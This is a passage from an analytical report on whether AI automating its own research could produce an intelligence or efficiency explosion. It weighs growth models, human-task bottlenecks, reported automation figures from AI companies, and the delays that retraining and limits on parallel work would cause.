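and A cancels. With chips fixed, the number of useful experiments never rises. If σ is below 1, progress runs into the ceiling as before.

The truth could lie in between. Suppose that doubling A multiplies the number of useful experiments by 2^θ. If θ = 1, the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the compute needed per unit of AI labour. If θ = 0, the number of useful experiments does not depend on A. When σ is below 1, research effort in the long run can grow only as fast as the number of experiments, which grows in proportion to A^θ, so a singularity requires r to exceed 1/θ. The table lists the conditions. The θ version extends the published models and is not a result from any of them.

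| How experiments respond to efficiency | σ above 1 | σ = 1 | σ below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain (θ = 0) | r > 1 | r > 1/(1 − γ) | β below 0 |
| Partial gain (θ between 0 and 1) | r > 1 | r > 1/(1 − γ + γθ) | r > 1/θ |
| Full gain (θ = 1) | r > 1 | r > 1 | r > 1 |

If σ is below 1, θ would have to be above 0.71 with an r of 1.4, or above 0.53 with an r of 1.9. The compute needed per experiment therefore doesn't have to fall quite as fast as the compute needed for AI labour, but it can't fall much more slowly.

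Davidson thinks history counts against a θ of zero. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is a serious problem for the idea that near-frontier experiments are indispensable, but it isn't conclusive, because the number of researchers rose steeply over the same period. Gundlach and colleagues also found that some algorithmic gains exist only because training runs grew, so part of that decade's progress may not have come from new research.

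Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* gives some evidence for the sceptic's side. It reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. But developers can already predict a good deal about large models from very small ones, and Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve these predictions. If AIs learned to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments, the number of useful experiments could grow even when A cancels.

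An efficiency explosion is also less exposed to this objection than an intelligence explosion, because a developer could hold the ability of its AI researchers constant and look only for ways to run them on less compute. Each test would then involve a model of the same ability, which would take less compute to train and run as software improved. Many changes that save compute when a model runs need no new training run, because engineers can time the old and new code and check that the outputs match.

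Cunningham and colleagues similarly expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, as in optimising inference, and less in designing new architectures. They warn that this progress may be a temporary spurt. If a piece of low-level code already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can only double its speed. Once the easily tested gains run out, researchers may have to turn to new architectures, where each test takes more compute.

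### What evidence could settle it

Chan and colleagues think the evidence on compute is mixed and that the main unknown is whether experiments must grow with frontier training runs. AI companies could answer this from their own records by reporting, for each method that ended up in a frontier model, how much compute their researchers used to establish that it worked. If that amount stayed level or fell while frontier runs grew, small experiments would be enough. If it remained a constant fraction of the frontier run, A would cancel. The companies would also have to include the compute used on methods that looked good in small tests but failed at scale, since ruling these out is part of research.

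Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to break down their spending on compute for experiments by research area and year, and found no public data on the compute companies use to run AI researchers. With both figures, economists could repeat Whitfill and Wu's test without assuming a fixed ratio, and could see how companies divide their chips as AI labour becomes cheaper. If labour gets cheaper relative to experiments, companies should move chips from running AI researchers to running experiments if σ is below 1, and in the other direction if σ is above 1. An unchanged split could mean either that σ is 1 or that experiments are getting cheaper at the same rate as labour. With a γ of two thirds, the threshold for r would be 3 in the first case and 1 in the second.

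## What if AI can do only part of the research?

The substitution L = C × A assumes that AI can do everything a human researcher does. Current systems can't, so people do the rest, and their number doesn't grow when efficiency improves. If their part is essential, a larger AI workforce may spend most of its time waiting for them.

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, 80 for writing code and 20 for reviewing it. If AI writes the code instantly but people still have to review it, the project takes 20 hours. Research is now five times as fast, and no further improvement in coding can make it faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it has run into this limit, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. As its model Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review became the constraint.

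### Why the remaining human tasks set the pace

In the coding example, nothing can replace review, but usually some substitution is possible. AI might write simpler code that people can check faster, or run many more tests. Here the elasticity of substitution, σ, applies to different research tasks rather than to labour and experiments. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and the ones that improve slowly increasingly limit overall progress. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which activities that don't improve take up a growing share of the total cost as others become more productive.

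The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, an economy produces output from many tasks, and machines take over more of them over time. Essential tasks that still need people hold back growth, however productive the machines become. The economists therefore emphasise full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

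A model can also rule this problem out by assumption. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold for explosive growth at only 13% of tasks automated, but this figure assumes that σ is 1, so human tasks never become a bottleneck. When σ is below 1, each further 1% of AI labour adds less to output than the last. The article takes this effect, "endogenous dampening", from work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti.

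### Can many weak researchers replace an excellent one?

The basic model measures research labour with a single number, so it also treats enough weak researchers as a perfect replacement for an excellent one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The basic model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. The same objection applies to copies of an AI, because a million copies may not see which research direction is promising if one copy can't.

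How much this matters depends on the work. When answers are easy to check, many AIs can make up for a lack of talent by trying thousands of ideas and keeping the best. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks much of AI research is like this. The Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes his argument that AI research resembles the kinds of mathematics in which AI has recently made a lot of progress through persistence. Adding more AIs helps less with choosing which compute-heavy experiment to run, because nobody can try every option.

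Tadepalli responds by splitting AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work one unit of compute yields on those tasks. More copies of an AI don't help with a task it can't do. Within each task, though, he still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, so an AI that writes better code with the same compute counts as more efficient. He considers this easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole. It also means that an AI with better research judgement than any human would count only as more efficient at that task, so his model leaves out an explosion that superhuman judgement might drive.

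### A model with human and automated tasks

In Tadepalli's model, a fixed team of H human researchers and a fixed stock of compute C share a large number of research tasks. People can do all of them. AI can do some, and u is the share that only people can do. AI labour is still L = C × A. (Tadepalli uses different letters and lets efficiency rise as a power, η, of a more general level of technology. Measuring technology by efficiency itself, as here, sets η to 1 and doesn't affect the conclusions.)

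As long as AI labour is plentiful, the best plan is to put people only on the tasks that AI can't do. Each automated task then gets L/(1 − u) of labour and each human task gets H/u. Combining the tasks with a constant elasticity of substitution σ gives total research effort

F = ((1 − u)^(1/σ) L^ρ + u^(1/σ) H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If AI could do so many tasks that each of them got less labour than each human task, some people would move back to help with the AI tasks. Every task would then get the same amount of labour, and F would be L + H. F again replaces L in Jones's equation.

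Finally, the same research that makes AI more efficient also makes it more capable, so the human share of tasks, u, falls in proportion to A^(−μ), where A is efficiency, but never reaches zero. If μ is 1, the human share halves whenever efficiency doubles.

The table shows F as a multiple of what the human team could do alone, calculated from the formula above with σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses.

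| AI labour compared with the human team | People needed for 50% of tasks | 10% of tasks | 1% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 10,000 times | 5.9 | 315 | 7,800 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 | 134,000 |

When people have to do half of the tasks, more AI labour soon stops helping. Going from ten times the human team to an unlimited amount raises research effort only from 4.3 to 5.9. This is the Baumol effect. With unlimited AI labour, F reaches a ceiling that depends only on the human team and the share of tasks left to it:

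F = H / u^(1/(1−σ))

If AI labour stays at ten times the human team and only capability improves, cutting the human share of tasks from 50% to 10% helps a lot, but cutting it from 10% to 1% achieves nothing. Automating a task spreads the same compute over more tasks without adding AI workers, and research effort can never exceed L + H, the combined human and AI labour. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to the population growth that Jones's model needs for steady growth.

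### The two conditions for a singularity

Research effort, F, can't outgrow either of these limits. The limit from total labour, L + H, eventually grows in proportion to A. The limit from human tasks grows in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)), because u falls as A rises. In the long run, F grows at the pace of the slower limit, in proportion to A^m, where m is the smaller of 1 and μ/(1−σ).

Substituting this into Jones's equation makes the growth rate of efficiency proportional to A^(λm−β). It keeps rising only if λm is greater than β. Since m is the smaller of two numbers, both have to be large enough:

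λ > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

The first condition is the one from the basic model. The second is new and requires the human share of tasks to shrink fast enough. With Tadepalli's extra exponent, the first condition becomes λη > β and the second stays the same.

Dividing both by β gives returns to research effort. Efficiency returns are λ/β, which is r in the basic model. Capability returns are λμ/((1 − σ)β), the number of times the human ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The lower of the two replaces r in the test for hyperbolic growth, so it must exceed 1. If σ is 1 or more, there is no human bottleneck and only the first condition matters.

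A singularity is therefore possible even though AI never takes over all of the research. This softens Aghion, Jones and Jones's conclusion, because the model requires automation to be fast but not complete. But the result depends on μ staying constant forever. If 1% of tasks always needed a person, the ceiling would stop rising and there would be no singularity. At σ = 0.61, that ceiling is 134,000 times the human team's output, so efficiency might reach physical limits long before it reached the ceiling. If tasks couldn't replace one another at all (σ = 0), the ceiling would be only 100 times the human team's output.

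### Inferring the automated share from time horizons

To test the second condition, Tadepalli needs to know how fast the human share of tasks is shrinking. Nobody has a public list of all AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so he uses a substitute from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's software and research tasks, the horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

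To turn this into a share of research, he assumes that the time a task takes an expert measures its difficulty, so a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He weights tasks by the hours they take. He also assumes that the hours spent on long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of the length cuts the hours spent on tasks longer than that to the same fraction of what they were. He estimates this fraction at 40%, so each time the horizon doubles, AI can do another 60% of the work that still needed people.

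Some of the growth in time horizons came from larger training runs, which fixed compute would rule out. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software, which implies that software progress alone cuts the human share of tasks by about 69% a year. Research input, which he measures by the staff of leading AI companies, has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Each doubling of research input therefore cuts the human share by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the human ceiling about 11-fold, or 3.45 doublings, so capability returns are 3.45.

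The 60% figure is weakly supported. METR had measured human times for 96 of the tasks he could use, and only 15 of those took longer than four hours, where he starts fitting the distribution. If he starts at one hour instead, each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30% of the remaining work, and capability returns fall to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks. Time may also be a poor measure of difficulty. An experienced researcher might take a minute to decide which of two ideas deserves a month of computing time, yet making that decision well could be one of the last things AI learns.

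### Which condition is harder to meet?

Unlike capability returns, which have a wide margin, efficiency returns have almost none. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, based on a weighted average of four sources that disagree sharply. Half the weight goes to the fall in the price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. The other half goes to three estimates of training efficiency, one of which counts only gains that don't depend on scale. Dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency (0.92) by that of research input (0.86) gives returns of 1.07.

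He then drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from ranges meant to span the published evidence.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws. Only the capability condition holds in another 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80% of draws, so in this model the quantity of AI labour is a more likely obstacle than the tasks left to people.

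The 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, as Tadepalli warns. It depends on the ranges he chose, and other reasonable choices would change it. He draws each input independently from records of past AI development, which may differ from research done largely by AI. He also varies only the inputs, not the model, so the 49% doesn't account for the chance that the model is wrong.

The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than the other five inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency progress, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The rate accounts for so much of the uncertainty because the four sources differ widely. The price data alone would give efficiency returns of about 1.4, while the scale-independent estimate alone would give only 0.1. The central estimate is so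 close to 1 that lowering it by 6% would prevent an explosion in the model.

In the model, compute only runs AI researchers, not experiments, so a shortage of experiments could stop the loop even if both conditions hold. Counting compute for experiments as research input would also change the calibration. Research input would grow about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, which would reduce efficiency returns to 0.8. Tadepalli uses this faster growth only as the upper end of his range.

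### How much of the research AI already does

AI companies have begun to publish their own measures of automation. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, which means doing large parts under close direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

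Anthropic reported these figures itself. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic weighted the categories by staff time but published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the individual ratings.

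The index approximates the automated share in Tadepalli's model, but the result depends heavily on which level counts as automated. With σ = 0.61, the ceiling is only 2.2 times what the human team could do alone if we count the 26% that Claude leads, but 366 times if we count the 90% in which Claude at least collaborates. The lower figure is closer to the model's sense of "automated", since people still direct the collaborative work closely.

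The index also gives a rough check on the time-horizon method. If the human share is the work that Claude doesn't lead, it fell from about 99% to 74% in six months, a drop of a quarter. The growth in time horizons would imply a drop of about 70% over the same period. The measured drop may be smaller simply because staff take time to hand over work that AI can already do. The two methods also cover different tasks, because Tadepalli's distribution describes only long ones. Still, capability returns may be lower than 3.45 suggests.

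Other numbers from Anthropic look larger. Cunningham and colleagues report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Staff surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is probably too high. In METR's survey of technical workers, the self-reported gain was between 1.4-fold and twofold.

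None of these figures measures the pace of AI progress. In September 2026, Anthropic still reported no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. It has since acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025, according to Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*. A team from METR then examined the company's internal data. Noahpinion reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration that began in late 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. If the pace did double, that guess implies that AI made it about 1.8 times as fast, which is less than twofold, so the later reports needn't contradict the September finding. But outsiders can't repeat the analysis, because METR relied on Anthropic's private capability index and other unpublished data.

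If these figures are roughly right, eight times the code came with about four times the self-assessed productivity and perhaps twice the progress. The gains are smaller for measures closer to the final result, as we would expect if research also needs work that AI speeds up less. But duplicated effort and ideas becoming harder to find could produce the same pattern, and the three figures cover different periods.

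Woodhouse concludes that if Anthropic's pace has doubled, the company has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines the term as requiring an AI system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and Anthropic wrote there that it had not reached that point.

OpenAI has published more about how much its staff use AI than about the results. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that OpenAI expects the work to be valuable, but the company didn't publish the starting share, so outsiders can't tell how large the share is now. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

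AI may be catching up in judgement as well as coding. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions made during AI research, in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The evidence from outside AI companies is more mixed. In one study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts rated AI-generated research ideas favourably compared with human ones. In another, AI systems that attempted whole research projects showed weaknesses in both judgement and execution.

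### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute. This doesn't require full automation, but even a large contribution from AI isn't necessarily enough. The product of three numbers has to exceed 1: the returns to research effort (r), the increase in research effort when AI becomes more capable, and the increase in capability when efficiency improves.

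The paper sets r to 1, because efficiency and research input have both grown about threefold a year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Gaining one point on the index takes roughly 15% more efficiency, so the loop sustains itself only if that point also raises research effort by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

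Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If engineers are now four times as productive, the estimated productivity gain averages about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is currently too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be strengthening.

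The 9% average is probably too high, because it uses the fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff, who were describing Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8, and because engineers' time is only one input to research. But the recent gain could be higher than the average. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight all of it, the recent gain would be about 17% per point, which is above the threshold.

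The threshold is just as uncertain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the higher estimate, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, so the 9% would be enough. But if research input has also grown faster, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests, r would be lower and the threshold higher. So the rate of efficiency progress can reverse the conclusion here, as it can in Tadepalli's model.

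In a note published by METR (2026), two of the co-authors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues also write that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their claim isn't an independent estimate.

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimating that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, compared with about 1.8 times based on the figures from Cunningham and colleagues. Much of that difference could come from different estimates of how much AI helps researchers. If the productivity gain over those 16 points were 1.4-fold to twofold, as in METR's survey, the same formula would require a loop about 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

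According to Noahpinion's summary, Naam also argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process, that returns to research diminish, and that further acceleration would take exponentially more money and compute. In a later post he argued that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. In September he also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating. METR's report on Anthropic has since weakened that last point, at least for that company. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

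AI can speed up research without the loop crossing the threshold. Suppose the feedback has strength x, so that each 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of x%, which leads to another of x²%, and so on. If x is below 1, these gains add up to 1/(1 − x)%. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues give an x of about 0.56, which would eventually make progress about 2.3 times as fast as without feedback. AI could therefore double an AI company's pace of progress and still leave it heading for steady growth, which would slow if its staff and chips stopped growing. To tell whether the loop had crossed the threshold, analysts would need to see whether the company's progress kept accelerating when those inputs grew no faster than before.

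## Can there be a singularity if each round of improvement takes time?

In the equations so far, every gain in efficiency enlarges the AI workforce as soon as someone finds it. In practice, AI researchers have to code and test an improvement, and sometimes train a new model, before it helps with further research. Ord argues that even a short delay can rule out a singularity. If every round of the feedback loop takes at least some minimum time, efficiency remains finite at every date, even when r is far above 1.

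### Super-exponential growth without a singularity

Ord begins with a weaker objection, which is that the singularity depends partly on the choice of equation. He replaces kA^p in the growth equation with f(A), which can be any positive function of A. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), so his test for a singularity, which adds up the time that every gain takes, becomes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

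If the integral is finite, A reaches infinity at t*; otherwise, A eventually passes every level but remains finite at every date. Super-exponential growth has a weaker requirement, that the growth rate, f(A)/A, rises without limit.

His counterexample, dA/dt = A log A, meets the second requirement but not the first. Its growth rate is log A, which increases by the same amount with each doubling of A. Starting from A = 2, successive doublings therefore take times roughly proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum has no upper limit. Going from 10 doublings to 100 takes about as long as going from 100 to 1,000.

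If f(A) is A(log A)² instead, the times shrink roughly as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Their sum is finite, so there is a singularity. A small change in the equation can therefore determine whether A ever becomes infinite.

Ord suggests that A log A might arise, for example, if AI researchers learn a little from one another. If A is the number of researchers and each one's contribution grows with log A, total progress is proportional to A log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil also preferred this equation because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

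But in Jones's model, multiplying A^(1+λ−β) by log A changes the outcome only if λ exactly equals β. There is still a singularity whenever λ exceeds β, and growth is still slower than exponential in the long run whenever λ is less than β. Ord says this possibility would be little more than an interesting footnote if delays didn't make the same kind of growth far more likely.

### Rounds of fixed length

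Let A_n be efficiency after n rounds of improvement. Each round adds an amount that depends on the level already reached:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Ord calls the time each round takes its generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations and epidemics. Suppose each round takes three months and adds A² to A, starting from A = 1.

| Time | Rounds completed | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
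| 3 months | 1 | 2 |
| 6 months | 2 | 6 |
| 9 months | 3 | 42 |
| 1 year | 4 | 1,806 |
| 15 months | 5 | 3.3 million |
| 18 months | 6 | 11 trillion |

In the corresponding differential equation, dA/dt = A² with time in units of three months, A reaches infinity after three months. In the version with rounds, A has only doubled by then. After that, it grows doubly exponentially but stays finite, because a finite number plus its square is finite and only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. The same argument rules out a singularity for any other f, however large the gains.

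Falling doubling times can wrongly suggest a singularity here. Efficiency doubles every eight days on average in the fifth round and every four days in the sixth, and the average doubling time keeps halving each round, approaching zero. In a hyperbolic model, doubling times shrink by a constant factor with each doubling, which produces a singularity. Here they shrink only with each round, and each round contains about twice as many doublings as the last, so every round still takes three months.

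We can add a similar delay to the basic model. Suppose research is continuous, but AI researchers can use an improvement only after a time T. The workforce is then C × A(t − T), where A(t − T) is the efficiency reached T ago:

dA/dt = δ (C × A(t − T))^λ A^(1−β)

Over any period of length T, past efficiency determines the size of the workforce. The equation then behaves like Jones's original model with a finite workforce, so efficiency cannot become infinite during that period or any later one.

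A delay in each round of improvement prevents a singularity, but progress still accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. When r is above 1, the number of times efficiency has doubled eventually grows by a factor of about r during each delay, so efficiency grows doubly exponentially.

The next table shows the effect of a three-month delay when λ = 0.7, β = 0.5 and efficiency initially grows fast enough to double in six months. The first improvements come into use after three months. These figures come from solving the equation above and are not Ord's.

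| | 32-fold gain | 1,024-fold | Million-fold | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1.8 years | 2.7 years | 3.4 years | 3.6 years |
| Three-month delay | 2.3 years | 3.7 years | 5.1 years | none |

The delay adds six months to the first gain and almost two years to the last. Even so, the million-fold gain takes about half of the ten years it would take at a constant growth rate. A forecast that ignored the delay would put a thousandfold gain in efficiency about a year too early and would predict a singularity at t* that never happens.

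### Rounds that get shorter

A singularity becomes possible again if the rounds themselves get shorter. Ord proves that there is one exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds finish by some date.
- The gains in A add up to infinity, so that those rounds take A past every finite level.

He calls these the Zeno condition and the boundlessness condition. The first is named after Zeno's paradoxes about infinitely many steps. Both conditions are necessary. Adding 1 to A in every round is enough if the rounds shorten quickly enough, so the gains don't have to grow.

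Two of Ord's examples show that a process with a singularity can grow far more slowly, for years, than one without. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2^A. The times have no finite sum, so there is no singularity, but if A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after just over two months. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to A. These times do have a finite sum, so there is a singularity after 8.4 years, but A has only reached about 100 after five years. Ord gives the rules, and the months and starting values are illustrative.

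Solomonoff's 1985 model, in which AIs do the research that makes computers faster, meets both conditions. Each round doubles computer speed. The first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so the whole series ends after four years. The rounds get shorter because the AIs work faster. Doubling the number of AIs would shorten them as much only if the AIs could divide the work perfectly.

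Moravec later found that the speed doesn't have to double each time. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 24 months, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, and the singularity comes after 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the rounds take 24, 12, 8 and 6 months, and their total grows without limit. For the total to be finite, speed must grow at least slightly faster than n × log n × log log n and so on, as in the continuous case.

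Neither model includes a step that faster AIs can't shorten. Suppose that three months of every round in Solomonoff's model go to manufacturing at a fixed pace, and only the other 21 months of the first round are research. The rounds then take 24, 13.5, 8.3 and 5.6 months, approaching three. After four years, when computers in Solomonoff's original model would become infinitely fast, the computers in this version are eight times as fast as at the start. Their growth then approaches an exponential rate of 16-fold a year.

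Ord thinks an explosion might follow a similar path. As AI takes over more of the research, rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential than before, until efficiency nears its limits. He assumes that every round raises efficiency by the same percentage. In Jones's model with r above 1, the percentage gain per round keeps rising, so growth would continue to accelerate even if rounds stayed the same length.

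Ord thinks growth can be dangerous without accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast as it would be with people alone, each year would bring a decade of progress. Companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to notice problems and respond, although the shape of the growth curve would be the same.

### How long a round of AI research takes

The generation time in AI depends on what researchers are improving. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can currently take three months or more, and consider them the most important time-intensive step. Post-training is usually much shorter, although it has been getting longer as developers rely on it more. Changes to the scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, can take effect in seconds. Some changes that make a model cheaper to run, such as storing its numbers less precisely (quantisation),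 can also take effect in seconds.

An efficiency explosion could therefore begin with very short rounds, because many improvements in inference efficiency don't require a new model. But these rounds change only part of the system. Ord gives the example of an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold. It might make some improvements but is very unlikely to improve forever if the model inside stays the same. Scaffold changes may be quick enough to meet the Zeno condition in his theorem but run out of gains. New training runs may be too slow to meet the condition, even if they keep producing gains.

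AI researchers could try to improve the same model many times through post-training and retrain it only occasionally. Chan and colleagues consider this a possible workaround but say there is no direct evidence on how far it can go.

### Can training runs keep getting shorter?

Better training efficiency can also shorten training runs. Eth and Davidson give the example of a two-month run and a 30-fold gain in efficiency. Developers could use a factor of three to cut the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. If they kept dividing gains this way, training time would approach zero. Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. They add that developers would have strong reasons to choose shorter runs when a model could soon become outdated.

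In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, Tom Davidson estimates how much retraining delays acceleration. His median guess is that software has to double five times before the pace of software research doubles, which corresponds to λ − β = 0.2 in Jones's model, as in the example above. For the whole loop to run twice as fast, retraining also has to take half as long. Developers can achieve this by using a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute. The pace of the loop therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an aggressive case where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two.

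Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model of what happens after full automation, starting with software progress about ten times as fast as today's. The table gives his estimates of the time until software reaches infinity, depending on how long the first training run takes.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | Without retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
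|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the spreadsheet, retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long, compared with 20% longer in the first analysis. Davidson attributes the difference to how suddenly automation arrives. The first analysis assumes that developers have already shortened their training runs as progress sped up, while the spreadsheet begins with long runs and very fast research. He concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in less than ten months unless training runs get much shorter beforehand or most of the progress comes from improvements that don't require retraining.

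These results don't refute Ord's objection. In the spreadsheet, developers train the AI continuously, and each bit of training immediately makes it more productive. Retraining uses compute and slows progress, but no round has a minimum length, so modeled growth can still become infinite. In the first analysis, the loop accelerates without limit only if training time can keep halving.

The division of gains also determines how quickly training time falls. With the split in Eth and Davidson's example, cutting a two-month run to one day requires an efficiency gain of about 320,000-fold. If only one doubling in six goes towards speed, as in Davidson's median case, the required gain is about 47 billion-fold. Efficiency might reach its limits before training took a day, let alone a second. In a pure efficiency explosion, developers wouldn't need to make the model more capable, so they could use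 every gain in training efficiency to shorten the run, and a 60-fold gain would be enough.

This still assumes that training time falls in proportion to compute. A training run consists of many steps, each using the results of the previous one, and adding chips can speed up each step only to a point. If an improvement reduces the arithmetic in each step but not the number of steps, the run may use half the compute but take more than half the time. Davidson acknowledges that retraining could slow an explosion much more if training doesn't parallelise well enough.

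### How much research can happen at once

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) applies the same concern to research as a whole. In Jones's model, doubling the number of researchers always multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, so a large enough workforce can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible because no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

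He therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at once. The ceiling depends on "parallelisation technology", the tools for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are an example. At any time, either the number of researchers or the ceiling limits progress, whichever is lower. The ceiling rises as the tools improve, but improving them also takes research.

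Trammell distinguishes three cases. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the workforce, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly but still fast enough for an explosion, the explosion happens later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

A simple formula, which isn't from his article, gives the condition for a singularity. Suppose the ceiling rises in proportion to A^ψ. Once it limits research, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(λψ−β), so there is a singularity only if ψ exceeds 1/r. An r above 1 is therefore necessary but no longer sufficient. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, ψ must exceed 0.71. At ψ = 0.85, growth is still hyperbolic, but if the ceiling applies from the start, the singularity is 7.6 years away instead of 3.6.

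Nobody has a good estimate of how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell thinks that in the past, research was usually limited more by a shortage of researchers than by a lack of ways to coordinate them. If so, we can learn little from historical estimates of r about a ceiling that would matter only after the workforce had grown enormously. AI researchers may also be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share code and results without years of training. This could raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, although Trammell expects developers to make the copies more varied eventually.

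He proposes giving AI teams of different sizes the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and measuring how far each gets in a fixed time. Researchers could then see at what team size extra agents stop helping, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. Keeping the time short and fixed would also help separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which are mixed together in historical data.

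### Why measured returns can't settle the question

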